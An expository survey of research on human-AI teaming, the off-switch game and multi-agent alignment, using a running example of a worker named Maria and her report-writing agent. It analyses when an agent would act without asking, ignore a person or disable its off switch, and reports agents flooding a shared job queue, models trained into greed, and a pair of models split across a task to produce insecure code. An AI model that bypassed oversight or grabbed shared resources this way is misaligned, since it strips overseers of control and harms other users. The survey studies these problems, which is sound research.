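In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) start from how people work together. They define "joint activity" as an extended set of actions by people coordinating with each other, and they give it four requirements. The participants must have a Basic Compact, an agreement, often unspoken, to work together and put the shared goal ahead of their own short-term aims. They must be able to predict each other and to direct each other, which means changing what the other does when conditions change.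 They must also maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge and assumptions they share.

The Basic Compact includes a duty to signal before dropping out, much like the duty to tell in Cohen and Levesque's theory of teamwork. Maintaining common ground takes constant work. At an army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander phoned one of his staff to make sure the staff member had noticed it. Similarly, if Maria learns at lunch that the report will go to the board instead of the engineers, she has to tell the agent, or it will spend the afternoon adding technical detail.

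Aircraft automation can fail to do this. If ice builds up on one wing, the automation can compensate without alerting the crew. When it reaches its limit, the crew suddenly has to take over a plane that is already in trouble. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues turned these ideas into a method for engineers. For every part of a joint task, engineers check whether the people and the agents are observable, predictable and directable. The conditions apply to both, even though their abilities differ.

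| Condition | What the agent does | What Maria does |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Marks what it has changed and which figures it could not confirm | Marks the sections she considers finished |
| Predictable | Keeps to the agreed outline | Doesn't reorder a chapter while the agent is checking it |
| Directable | Stops or changes course when she asks | Responds to a warning that two totals don't match |

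In coactive design, directing someone can mean giving a warning or a suggestion as well as an order. An agent can therefore direct a person without having authority over them, so the two can be equals in the task even when they are unequal in authority.

Johnson and colleagues also distinguish hard from soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one side can't do its part without the other. For example, only Maria may open the supplier contracts, and only the agent can check 4,000 invoices in an hour. Interdependence is soft when help is optional but useful, such as a message that a chapter is running late. They observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle the soft kind. More information isn't always better, though, because Maria may miss the agent's note about the totals if it also reports every punctuation change.

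Johnson's institute used the method in a 2013 contest for simulated disaster robots and finished first of 26 teams. That result can't show how much the method contributed.

### How two partners adapt to each other

People who work together also adjust to each other as they go. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) models this with two simulated agents who move through a maze and must press the same button, red or blue. Each agent watches the other's movements, updates its belief about which button they are heading for, and chooses its next move partly to make its own intention clear. When neither has a strong preference, they gradually settle on one button.

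When only one partner knows the right button, it becomes the leader and takes a longer route so that the follower doesn't have to guess. The short route takes three moves, but the first two lead to a spot midway between the buttons, so the follower can't yet tell which one is right. The long route takes five moves but turns towards the right button at once. Similarly, an agent that tells Maria which section it is about to change takes a little extra time so that she doesn't have to guess.

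Adapting can also backfire. Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adjusts to its operator, the less the operator can predict it. If Maria shortens her sentences to match the agent while the agent lengthens its own to match her, the report will still be in two styles. One of them has to stop adjusting for a while, or they have to discuss which style to use.

In practice, people have done most of the adapting. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players*, argue that many joint systems work adequately only because their human members make up for machines that don't communicate.

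### Learning to cook with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how agents that had never practised with people coordinate with them. They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it out and serve it. Both cooks receive the same reward for every soup. The game had five kitchens, with obstacles to coordination such as narrow corridors or a counter between the cooks.

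Agents had already beaten strong human players in games like Go after training by self-play. But Go is competitive, so a human mistake only helps the agent. In one of the researchers' examples of a cooperative game, an agent counts on a reward of 8 because it expects its partner to choose well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. Relying on a perfect partner is therefore risky when an agent has to cooperate with people.

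The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others within a population of agents. They trained a third kind with a model of human play, which had learned to imitate recordings of people playing together, about 16 per kitchen. To test the agents in simulation, they paired them with a second human model built from separate recordings. The first two kinds did very well with partners trained the same way but much worse with the second human model. The third kind did considerably better with that model than the first two did.

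Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated person couldn't do.

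The self-play agents kept those habits when playing with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went only one way round and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. It kept to the short route when fetching soup, but mostly let the person choose the route for carrying onions.

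The agent may have learned how people behave from the human model, or training with the model may just have exposed it to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. But in 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without any human data, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The agent trained with many self-play agents and with copies of them saved earlier in their training, when they were less skilled. It scored higher with people than an agent trained with a human model, and people preferred it. Variety in training partners therefore matters a great deal, at least when the alternative is a crude model of a person.

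Later work combined the two approaches. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that generates many different partners and can use a small amount of human data to make them more like people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds training against partners chosen to be difficult. Tests with real people are still needed, because *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models built from Carroll's recordings did not cover the full range of human play.

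Designers can also help the person adapt. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of the game in which arrows show the person where the agent will probably go next.

The Overcooked agents learned only from the game, whereas language models learn from human writing and start with many human habits. Language models can still overestimate how obvious their choices are, as they did when they invented a light signal for "cat" and expected their partner to know it.

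### The assistance game

Both players in *Overcooked* know what counts as success, but Maria may not have told her agent whether she wants the report short, cautious or persuasive. An assistance game models this situation with two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on.

In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, both players receive

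$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

at each step, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the assistant's. The goal is $\theta$, and the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. If Maria deletes three long footnotes, the agent should conclude that she probably dislikes the other long footnotes too.

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant have the same interests but different knowledge, so the assistant has a reason to ask questions, watch and accept corrections. Common training methods reward an assistant for answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to look helpful rather than be helpful. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the person's real goal.

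Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in most earlier experiments. A standard learning method failed. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then trained the assistant to predict the house plan and the person's next actions separately, and to plan ahead using those predictions.

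With a simulated person, the new assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert built 3 per cent. In a test with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone, once with each assistant and once with a human expert. Participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the row.

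A house with a fixed plan is an easy case. Maria may not know what she wants from the report until she sees a draft, and the draft may change her mind. An assistant that influences her goal can't treat it as a fixed fact to discover, and this version of the game can't represent that influence.

### When an agent should let a person stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering one action, and only the person knows its value. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the agent off.

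Suppose the agent wants to send the finished report to the board. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Maria would welcome this, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that she would be horrified, which is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. If it sends the report without asking, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2.$$

If it asks and Maria judges correctly, she approves only when the action is good:

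$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

Asking is worth 6 more than doing nothing, the next best choice. The agent doesn't need a separate rule to obey her, because it shares her goals and learns from her decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

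Now suppose Maria errs one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. She approves a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times (-20) = 3.2.$$

If $e$ is her chance of error, the value is $6 - 14e$, so the agent should ask unless she is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time.

A more confident agent has much less reason to wait:

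| Agent's chance that the action is good | Act at once | Ask, if Maria never errs | Ask, if she errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

At 0.90, the agent already does slightly better by ignoring a person who errs one time in five. Sometimes it should ignore the person, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident agent will treat an adult the same way. Making the agent permanently unsure doesn't solve this, because an agent with no idea what people want can't do anything useful for them.

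The kind of error also matters. Suppose Maria is still wrong one time in five overall, but all her mistakes are approvals of bad actions. Asking her is then worth only 2. If all her mistakes are rejections of good actions, asking is worth 4. If she approves everything without reading it, asking is worth −2, the same as if the agent had never asked.

### Objections to the off-switch argument

The calculation assumes that the agent wants what Maria wants, but doesn't explain how to build such an agent. It also assumes that asking doesn't burden Maria, that there is just one decision, and that her answer is the agent's only source of information. If the interruption subtracts 4 from the value of asking, then asking a person who errs one time in five is worth −0.8, and the agent should do nothing. If the agent has other ways to learn, it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself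 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this last problem.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) works out what the agent would do given any beliefs and any pattern of human error. This removes some convenient mathematical assumptions from the original analysis, but the agent's deference still depends on what it believes about the person.

Private information causes trouble even if the person reasons without error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has a program that will delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

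| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program would give −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because it would give +2. The overall average is then 1. The pair does better if the agent runs the program for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the program for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75. An agent that shares the person's goal perfectly would therefore sometimes act without asking her.

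The agent could fix this by telling the person which program it has. The person could then approve exactly the two good combinations, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person. But if it can communicate only part of what it knows, more communication sometimes makes it defer less. A designer should therefore check that an agent's request for approval contains the facts the person needs to decide.

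In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions two further assumptions. An agent might not value learning, in which case Maria's answer gives it no reason to wait. Even an agent that values learning might not be certain that it will learn her actual preferences from what she does.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the system's advice just when it would help them most. He proposes that they commit in advance to following it. This makes most sense for repeated decisions, such as reading one kind of scan, where someone can check from past results that the system is usually right. It makes less sense for deciding whether Maria wants her report sent, since she is the authority on what she wants.

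### How well mixed teams perform

The largest survey of earlier experiments supports part of Himmelreich's worry. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

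When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two did better than either alone. When the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered the score, presumably because people overruled the AI when it was right. Combinations also did worse than the stronger of the two alone at making decisions, such as whether a review was fake. At creating something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Few of the experiments involved creative work, and nearly all of the systems were much weaker than current agents.

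More recent experiments mostly concern work with language models.

| Experiment | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), *The Cybernetic Teammate* | 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI | Compared with one person without AI, quality rose 0.24 standard deviations for pairs without AI, 0.37 for one person with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI |
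| Ju and Aral (2025), *Collaborating with AI Agents* | 2,310 people made advertisements with another person or with an agent that could edit the same document | In the first version of the paper, 60 per cent more output per worker with an agent, with better text but worse images |
| METR (2025) | 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI allowed at random | Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had sped them up by 20 per cent |
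| Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* | 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant | Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on a later quiz, and the others 67 per cent |

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. But the AI never worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the people added.

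Ju and Aral's experiment is closest to Maria's case because the agent could write and edit alongside its partner. Their output figure is easy to misread, since a pair of people contains two workers. If only people count as workers, someone with an agent produced about four-fifths as much as two people together. The two kinds of team made advertisements that performed about equally well when the researchers ran them online.

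METR's result is out of date as a measure of speed. In a follow-up with tools from late 2025, METR estimated that programmers worked faster with AI, but it considered the estimates unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The first group's misjudgment of how AI affected their speed is still worrying, because programmers who can't tell whether an agent is speeding them up may also misjudge when to rely on it.

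Shen and Tamkin's study used a chat assistant rather than an autonomous agent, and tested people immediately after one short exercise. The differences were largest on questions about finding errors. If the same happens over months of work, people who let an agent do most of a job will become worse at checking it. This would raise $e$ in the off-switch calculation while the agent became more confident, and both changes would weaken the agent's reason to defer.

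None of these studies used the strongest agents of late 2026. If the pattern from the older experiments continues, people will add less and less to accuracy on tasks where agents do better alone. People may still need to take part because someone has to decide what the task is for.

### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether to call such an agent a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools under human control. In his view, the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people, when computers are most useful for what people can't do, and obscures the fact that a machine can't take responsibility. Klein and colleagues also had doubts in 2004, although they were writing about how to make machines better team players. They expected that agents might one day be team members, but only in the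 way that a young child or a novice can be. They were thinking of how literal-minded machines were, a limitation that language models have since overcome to a large extent.

Researchers in human-agent teaming reply that "teammate" describes how the work is organised. In a 2022 review of the field, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues count an agent as a team member if it has its own role, some freedom in how it acts, and tasks that depend on other members' tasks. These criteria don't require the agent to be like a person. Johnson and colleagues prefer "teammate" because designers who think of a machine as a tool or as fully independent tend to overlook how it and its users depend on each other.

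One example is a blind person with a guide dog. The person relies on the dog's sight, and the dog relies on the person to choose the destination. Guide dogs also learn to refuse an order to step into traffic. The dog is an equal in part of the task, but nobody thinks it shares legal responsibility for an accident.

The two sides agree on much of the design, including that the agent should show what it is doing and that people should be able to direct it. Whether to call the agent a peer matters more for what people expect of it. If the report gives the board a false total, Maria can't share the blame with the agent as she could with a colleague. The agent can't lose its job or pay compensation, so the responsibility falls on her, her employer or the agent's supplier. They should settle who is responsible before the report goes out, especially if the agent made thousands of changes that no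 one person could have checked.

Calling the agent a teammate or a tool may also affect how much Maria checks. People who divide work with a trusted colleague stop reading each other's half, and Maria might do the same if she thinks of the agent as a teammate. If she thinks of it as a tool, she might dismiss a correct warning about her totals. Researchers could test this by giving people the same agent under both names and counting how many planted errors and correct warnings they miss. The agent could address the problem more directly by marking the passages it is least sure of, so that Maria knows where to look.

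A reasonable rule is that either Maria or the agent may pause the work, but only Maria may restart it. The agent can then refuse to send a report with mismatched totals, and Maria can stop the agent without first persuading it. This gives the agent a say in the task but leaves the final authority with her. The rule conflicts with Himmelreich's proposal, because a person who has committed to follow the system can't also keep the right to stop it whenever she likes. She could limit that commitment to a narrow set of decisions and keep her right to stop everything else.

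Pausing works for a report, which can sit unfinished overnight. A car on a motorway can't simply pause, so its designers have to work out in advance how it can stop safely.

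## If every agent serves its own user faithfully, are the users well served together?

Maria's agent serves her well if it writes the report she wants and lets her stop it. Even if every agent does as much for its own principal and none wishes anyone harm, groups of agents may still need further work. A developer might miss that need because nearly all work on AI safety has concerned a single system, often serving a single person, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

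### Four boats on one lake

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a model of a shared resource that illustrates the problem. Put in terms of fishing, four agents each run a boat for a different owner on a lake that holds 16 tonnes of fish. In each of 20 seasons, an agent either restrains itself and catches an eighth of the fish, or grabs and catches a quarter. If $S$ tonnes are left after the catch, the stock grows before the next season to

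$$S + 2S\left(1 - \frac{S}{16}\right),$$

up to a limit of 16.

If all four agents restrain themselves, each catches 2 tonnes a season, and the 8 tonnes left grow back to 16. Each owner gets 40 tonnes over the 20 seasons. If all four grab, each catches 4 tonnes in the first season and no fish are left to breed.

Suppose each agent has to choose one plan and keep to it for all 20 seasons. The table shows how many tonnes each agent's owner gets in total.

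| How many of the other three grab | The agent restrains itself | The agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| One | 23.1 | 12.5 |
| Two | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Three | 3.1 | 4.0 |

An agent that expects the others to restrain themselves serves its owner best by grabbing. If all four reason this way, each owner gets 4 tonnes instead of 40. This is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to restraint alone would lower its own catch to 3.1 tonnes. In the only other equilibria with fixed plans, exactly one agent grabs and the other three keep restraining themselves, because any one of them that joined in would cut its own catch from 23.1 tonnes to 12.5. Every owner would like their own agent to be the one that grabs, and faithful service can't determine which one does.

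Agents can do better with plans that respond to what happened last season, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is harder in a larger group. In Willis and colleagues' games, each agent learns how many others restrained themselves but not which ones, so it can't punish a cheat without punishing everyone else.

### 2.4 million requests

Anthropic saw a similar failure when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that made requests less often would probably have lost its place to the others. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if all the agents had made fewer requests, so the size of the loss is unknown.

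Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, cite a similar case from outside the laboratory. Programs collecting training data for language models competed to download code from small hosting sites, and their combined traffic took some of the sites down.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

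| Failure | What the agents want | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same outcome | Two cars make way for an ambulance on opposite sides of the road |
| Conflict | Partly different outcomes | Four boats empty a lake |
| Collusion | To gain together where people want them to compete | Sellers fix a price |

In a test of the ambulance case, one copy of GPT-3.5 had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and another had learned to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The failures happened mainly because each copy did what its training had taught it, not because of weak reasoning, so a newer, stronger model could fail in the same way if it had no time to communicate.

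"Conflict" here means any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which one agent could have done better without another doing worse. The agents needn't be hostile. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can find a table. The researchers expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, but they don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability could make worse.

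Collusion challenges the claim about faithful agents in a different way, because agents that fix prices serve their own principals very well. The group has failed only if we also count the interests of the customers who pay those prices.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever that does to other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them.

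The agent that grabs while the other three restrain themselves gains 6.1 tonnes for its owner, but the other owners lose about 51 tonnes between them. The agent is directly aligned but not socially aligned. For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment requires a system to give harms to others the weight that society would give them. It doesn't require eliminating all externalities. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, for example, and most societies accept this because consumers benefit.

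The lake example also shows that direct alignment describes an agent's goals, not its owner's results. All four agents are directly aligned, yet when they all grab, they deliver a tenth of what their owners could have had. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) formalizes this distinction by measuring separately how closely each agent shares its principal's goals, how closely the parties' goals fit together, and how capable the agents are, both individually and as a group. Any of these measures can be high or low regardless of the others.

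### Could capable agents negotiate their way out?

A defender of the original claim can reply that the four agents in the example are not very good. A capable agent would foresee the empty lake and propose that everyone hold back. Each owner would gain an extra 36 tonnes, so the other agents would have good reason to accept. If an agent couldn't arrange a deal, it would at least warn its owner. On this view, serving a principal faithfully already includes seeking agreements that benefit them, so no second kind of alignment is needed.

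*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* contains a formal version of this reply. Its measures must be defined so that if agents are as capable as possible and perfectly aligned with their principals, the principals together do as well as they can. "Capable" includes the ability to reach the best joint outcome, so the reply is true by definition for ideal agents. The remaining question is how close real agents can come to that ideal.

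One obstacle is the effort bargaining takes. Suppose an extra request to a shared service saves one user 5 seconds and delays 10,000 others by a hundredth of a second each. The total delay is 100 seconds, twenty times the gain, but nobody would negotiate over a hundredth of a second. Willis and colleagues describe assistants in this position, which don't know each other's identity and decide too quickly for their users to approve each choice. They also have no channel for negotiating, so even a clever agent couldn't propose an agreement. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

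Making the agents more intelligent doesn't solve the problem of private information either. Each agent on the lake has a reason to claim that its owner needs more fish than the other owners do, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies even to perfect reasoners.

Some of the people affected may have no agent in the negotiation. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which agents for a charity, two governments and a transport company have to arrange medical aid after an earthquake. The charity wants to send aid where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep its costs down and fulfil its contracts. The agents might well reach a deal that all four principals like. But none of them represents the injured, and the deal could leave out a district that neither government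 cares about, in which case agents that were better at negotiating would only reach the same deal faster.

Agents can also be unequal. Suppose the strongest agent on the lake insists on grabbing and the other three give in. Its owner gets 46.1 tonnes and the other owners get 23.1 each. The agents' negotiation leaves all four owners far better off than an empty lake would, but three of them lose more than two-fifths of what equal restraint would have given them. These three may never find out, since Anthropic's employees hardly noticed the difference between a strong agent and a weak one.

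The defence works best for a few agents of similar ability that can talk, can check what the others do, and affect nobody else. Those conditions are realistic for two coding agents in one company, but much less so for millions of assistants that share the internet.

### Alignment between agents

The opposing view is that an agent can competently carry out the right intention and still produce a bad result because of what other agents are doing at the same time. Some researchers call the missing property inter-agent alignment, meaning the fit between what well-intentioned agents try to do and what happens when they all do it. On this view, developers have to train and test for it separately.

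Both sides accept that agents need some skill at reaching good joint outcomes, but they disagree about whether that skill will develop by itself as models improve. We can learn little from the defender's ideal agent about agents that are good enough for companies to use but not good enough to settle their conflicts with others, and Anthropic's queue suggests that such agents already exist. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents naturally produces coordination.

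Carichon and colleagues go further and argue that alignment is a continuing social process. An agent has to fit the goals of other agents, its user's preferences and general human values, and these can come into conflict as agents influence one another. Much of their evidence comes from research on people, who tend to defer to confident colleagues and suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. Language-model agents may do the same, but this has to be tested on them directly.

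Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several tests of this kind and concludes that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned as a whole. In one of them, by Nakamura and colleagues, agents shared a goal and were not told to collude, but private channels led them to pursue conflicting goals and lowered the group's performance. Großmann cautions that the studies define alignment in different ways and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, call a group misaligned when it departs from the opinion it would otherwise have settled on, which may have little to do with what any user wants.

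He also doubts that aligning whole groups would solve the problem, since the same question would arise in an aligned group's dealings with other groups and with human institutions.

### Whose interests, with what weight?

Anyone who wants to train agents to consider others has to decide who the others are. On the lake, they could be the other three owners, everyone in the nearest town, or people who will want to fish there in thirty years. Korinek and Balwit point out that a company's system can be socially aligned within the company while it harms a competitor. They also observe that larger groups usually agree on less, so including more people leaves the agent with fewer clear instructions.

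The next decision is how to combine the interests that count. Suppose the agents responding to the earthquake can deliver either 900 doses of medicine to a city and 100 to a mountain district, or 400 to the city and 300 to the district. If the two places need equal amounts, a rule that maximises the total picks the first plan, and a rule that does the most for the worst-off picks the second.

Voting doesn't always help. If three principals rank three plans as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then two out of three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever plan the group chooses, a majority would rather have another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining people's rankings either can produce a cycle like this or breaks some other reasonable condition, for instance by letting one person decide everything.

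People who disagree about most things still agree about some, such as that saving lives is good. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a more modest standard, under which a system respects those shared preferences and otherwise leaves its operator free. All four owners prefer 40 tonnes each to 4 tonnes each, so this standard would forbid emptying the lake, but it wouldn't determine how the owners should share the catch.

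There remains the matter of how much an agent may give up on its user's behalf. Let $w$ be the weight an agent gives to a tonne of somebody else's fish, where a tonne of its own owner's fish counts as 1. Grabbing while the others restrain themselves gains 6.1 tonnes and costs the others 50.8, so the agent should restrain itself if

$$50.8\,w > 6.1, \quad\text{or}\quad w > 0.12.$$

A little concern for others is therefore enough to save the lake. At $w = 0.15$, an agent does best by holding back whatever the others do, and four such agents get 40 tonnes each.

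But the same agent restrains itself even when the other three grab. Its owner then gets 3.1 tonnes instead of 4, while each of the others gets 6.2 instead of 4. An owner who never agreed to this sacrifice could fairly call the agent unfaithful. The principals in Anthropic's programming contest have the same complaint, because their agents gave up their instructions after losing. A designer could limit the sacrifice by having an agent consider the interests only of partners that consider its own.

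### Training agents to return favours

Piche and colleagues trained language models in this way on three two-player games, including one in which the players divide items they value differently. For example, there might be ten books, worth 10 each to A and 1 each to B, and ten hats, worth 1 each to A and 10 each to B. Each player says how many of each item it wants, and if the claims on an item add up to more than ten, the players share it in proportion to their claims.

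| | B asks only for hats | B asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks only for books** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **A asks for everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to increase its own reward and treats the other agent as part of its environment. Several open models that had started out fairly cooperative became greedy in all three games, although nobody had told them to exploit anyone.

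The alternative, called Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected. If $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage at step $t$ and $A^2_t$ is its partner's, the new method replaces $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts by time and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum describes how well things have recently gone for the agent. If they have gone well, training reinforces actions that help the partner, and if they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner. Take an action that costs the agent 1 and gains the partner 3, with $\beta\gamma = 0.5$. If the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2 and the agent learns to repeat the favour. If the sum is −2, the total is −4 and it learns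 to stop.

Agents trained this way reached higher joint payoffs in all three games and still resisted greedy partners. When the researchers held one of these agents fixed and let an ordinary agent learn against it, the ordinary agent became more cooperative. The existing model GPT-OSS-120B, run with little reasoning, was too cooperative, and greedy agents learned to exploit it. The results for the trained agents are the best evidence so far that training can help, and the objection about sacrifice doesn't apply because these agents still pursue their own reward.

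The method has not been shown to work for anything like the lake or the job queue. All three games have two players, so an agent always knows who treated it badly. The agent also needs access to its partner's rewards during training, though not afterward. That access is easy to arrange when one developer runs both agents but unlikely between competing companies.

### Testing whole populations

Developers can also test how agents behave in groups before releasing them. Willis and colleagues asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for the shared-resource game and two others. In half of the instructions, they told the model to look after the group, and in the other half, to look after itself. The models turned each strategy into a short program, which a developer can read and reject before anyone uses it. Because the programs run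 without further calls to a model, the researchers could put up to 256 agents in one game.

They then simulated 512 users who occasionally compared results with another user and tended to copy whichever model and instruction had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly. The payoffs in one of the games help explain why. Each player can contribute 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. For each unit contributed, a player gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

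In the lake simulation, an agent that grabs always catches twice as much as its neighbours that don't, so an owner who compares catches will want an agent that grabs. This is a serious problem for any proposal to make agents more considerate, because users' choices could undo what developers achieve by training. The simulation is deliberately pessimistic, since its agents are anonymous and can't communicate, and the models used little reasoning.

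Other tests confirm that a good result for one agent doesn't carry over to a group. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which two models, each used alone, produced a certain kind of insecure code less than 3 per cent of the time. When someone gave the hard parts of the work to the stronger model and the objectionable parts to the less careful one, the pair produced it 43 per cent of the time.

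In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali (2026) had groups of agents judge alerts and added a few agents that always argued for the same decision. Under this attack, groups sometimes reached very different decisions on alerts that a single agent judged almost identically. But a group's behaviour before the attack predicted how far it would shift, and the same calibration worked for groups of 24 and 48 agents. Testers may therefore need to run the whole group, but they may not need to try every attack on it.

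Even after 30 rounds of pressure, Magistrali's groups returned to their earlier average behaviour once she removed the stubborn agents. De Marzo and colleagues' groups, however, kept their new opinion. The tasks were different, and an alert may give agents something to judge besides each other's views. Until somebody tests that explanation, a developer can't assume that a group will recover by itself.

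### Writing it into a model's specification

Some developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. It could include instructions for dealing with other agents, such as keeping agreements with them or leaving room for others on a shared service. Adding these instructions would take little work, and they would apply to every copy of a model at once, including copies that never deal with the same agent twice. Users could also read the specification to learn in advance what their agent might give up.

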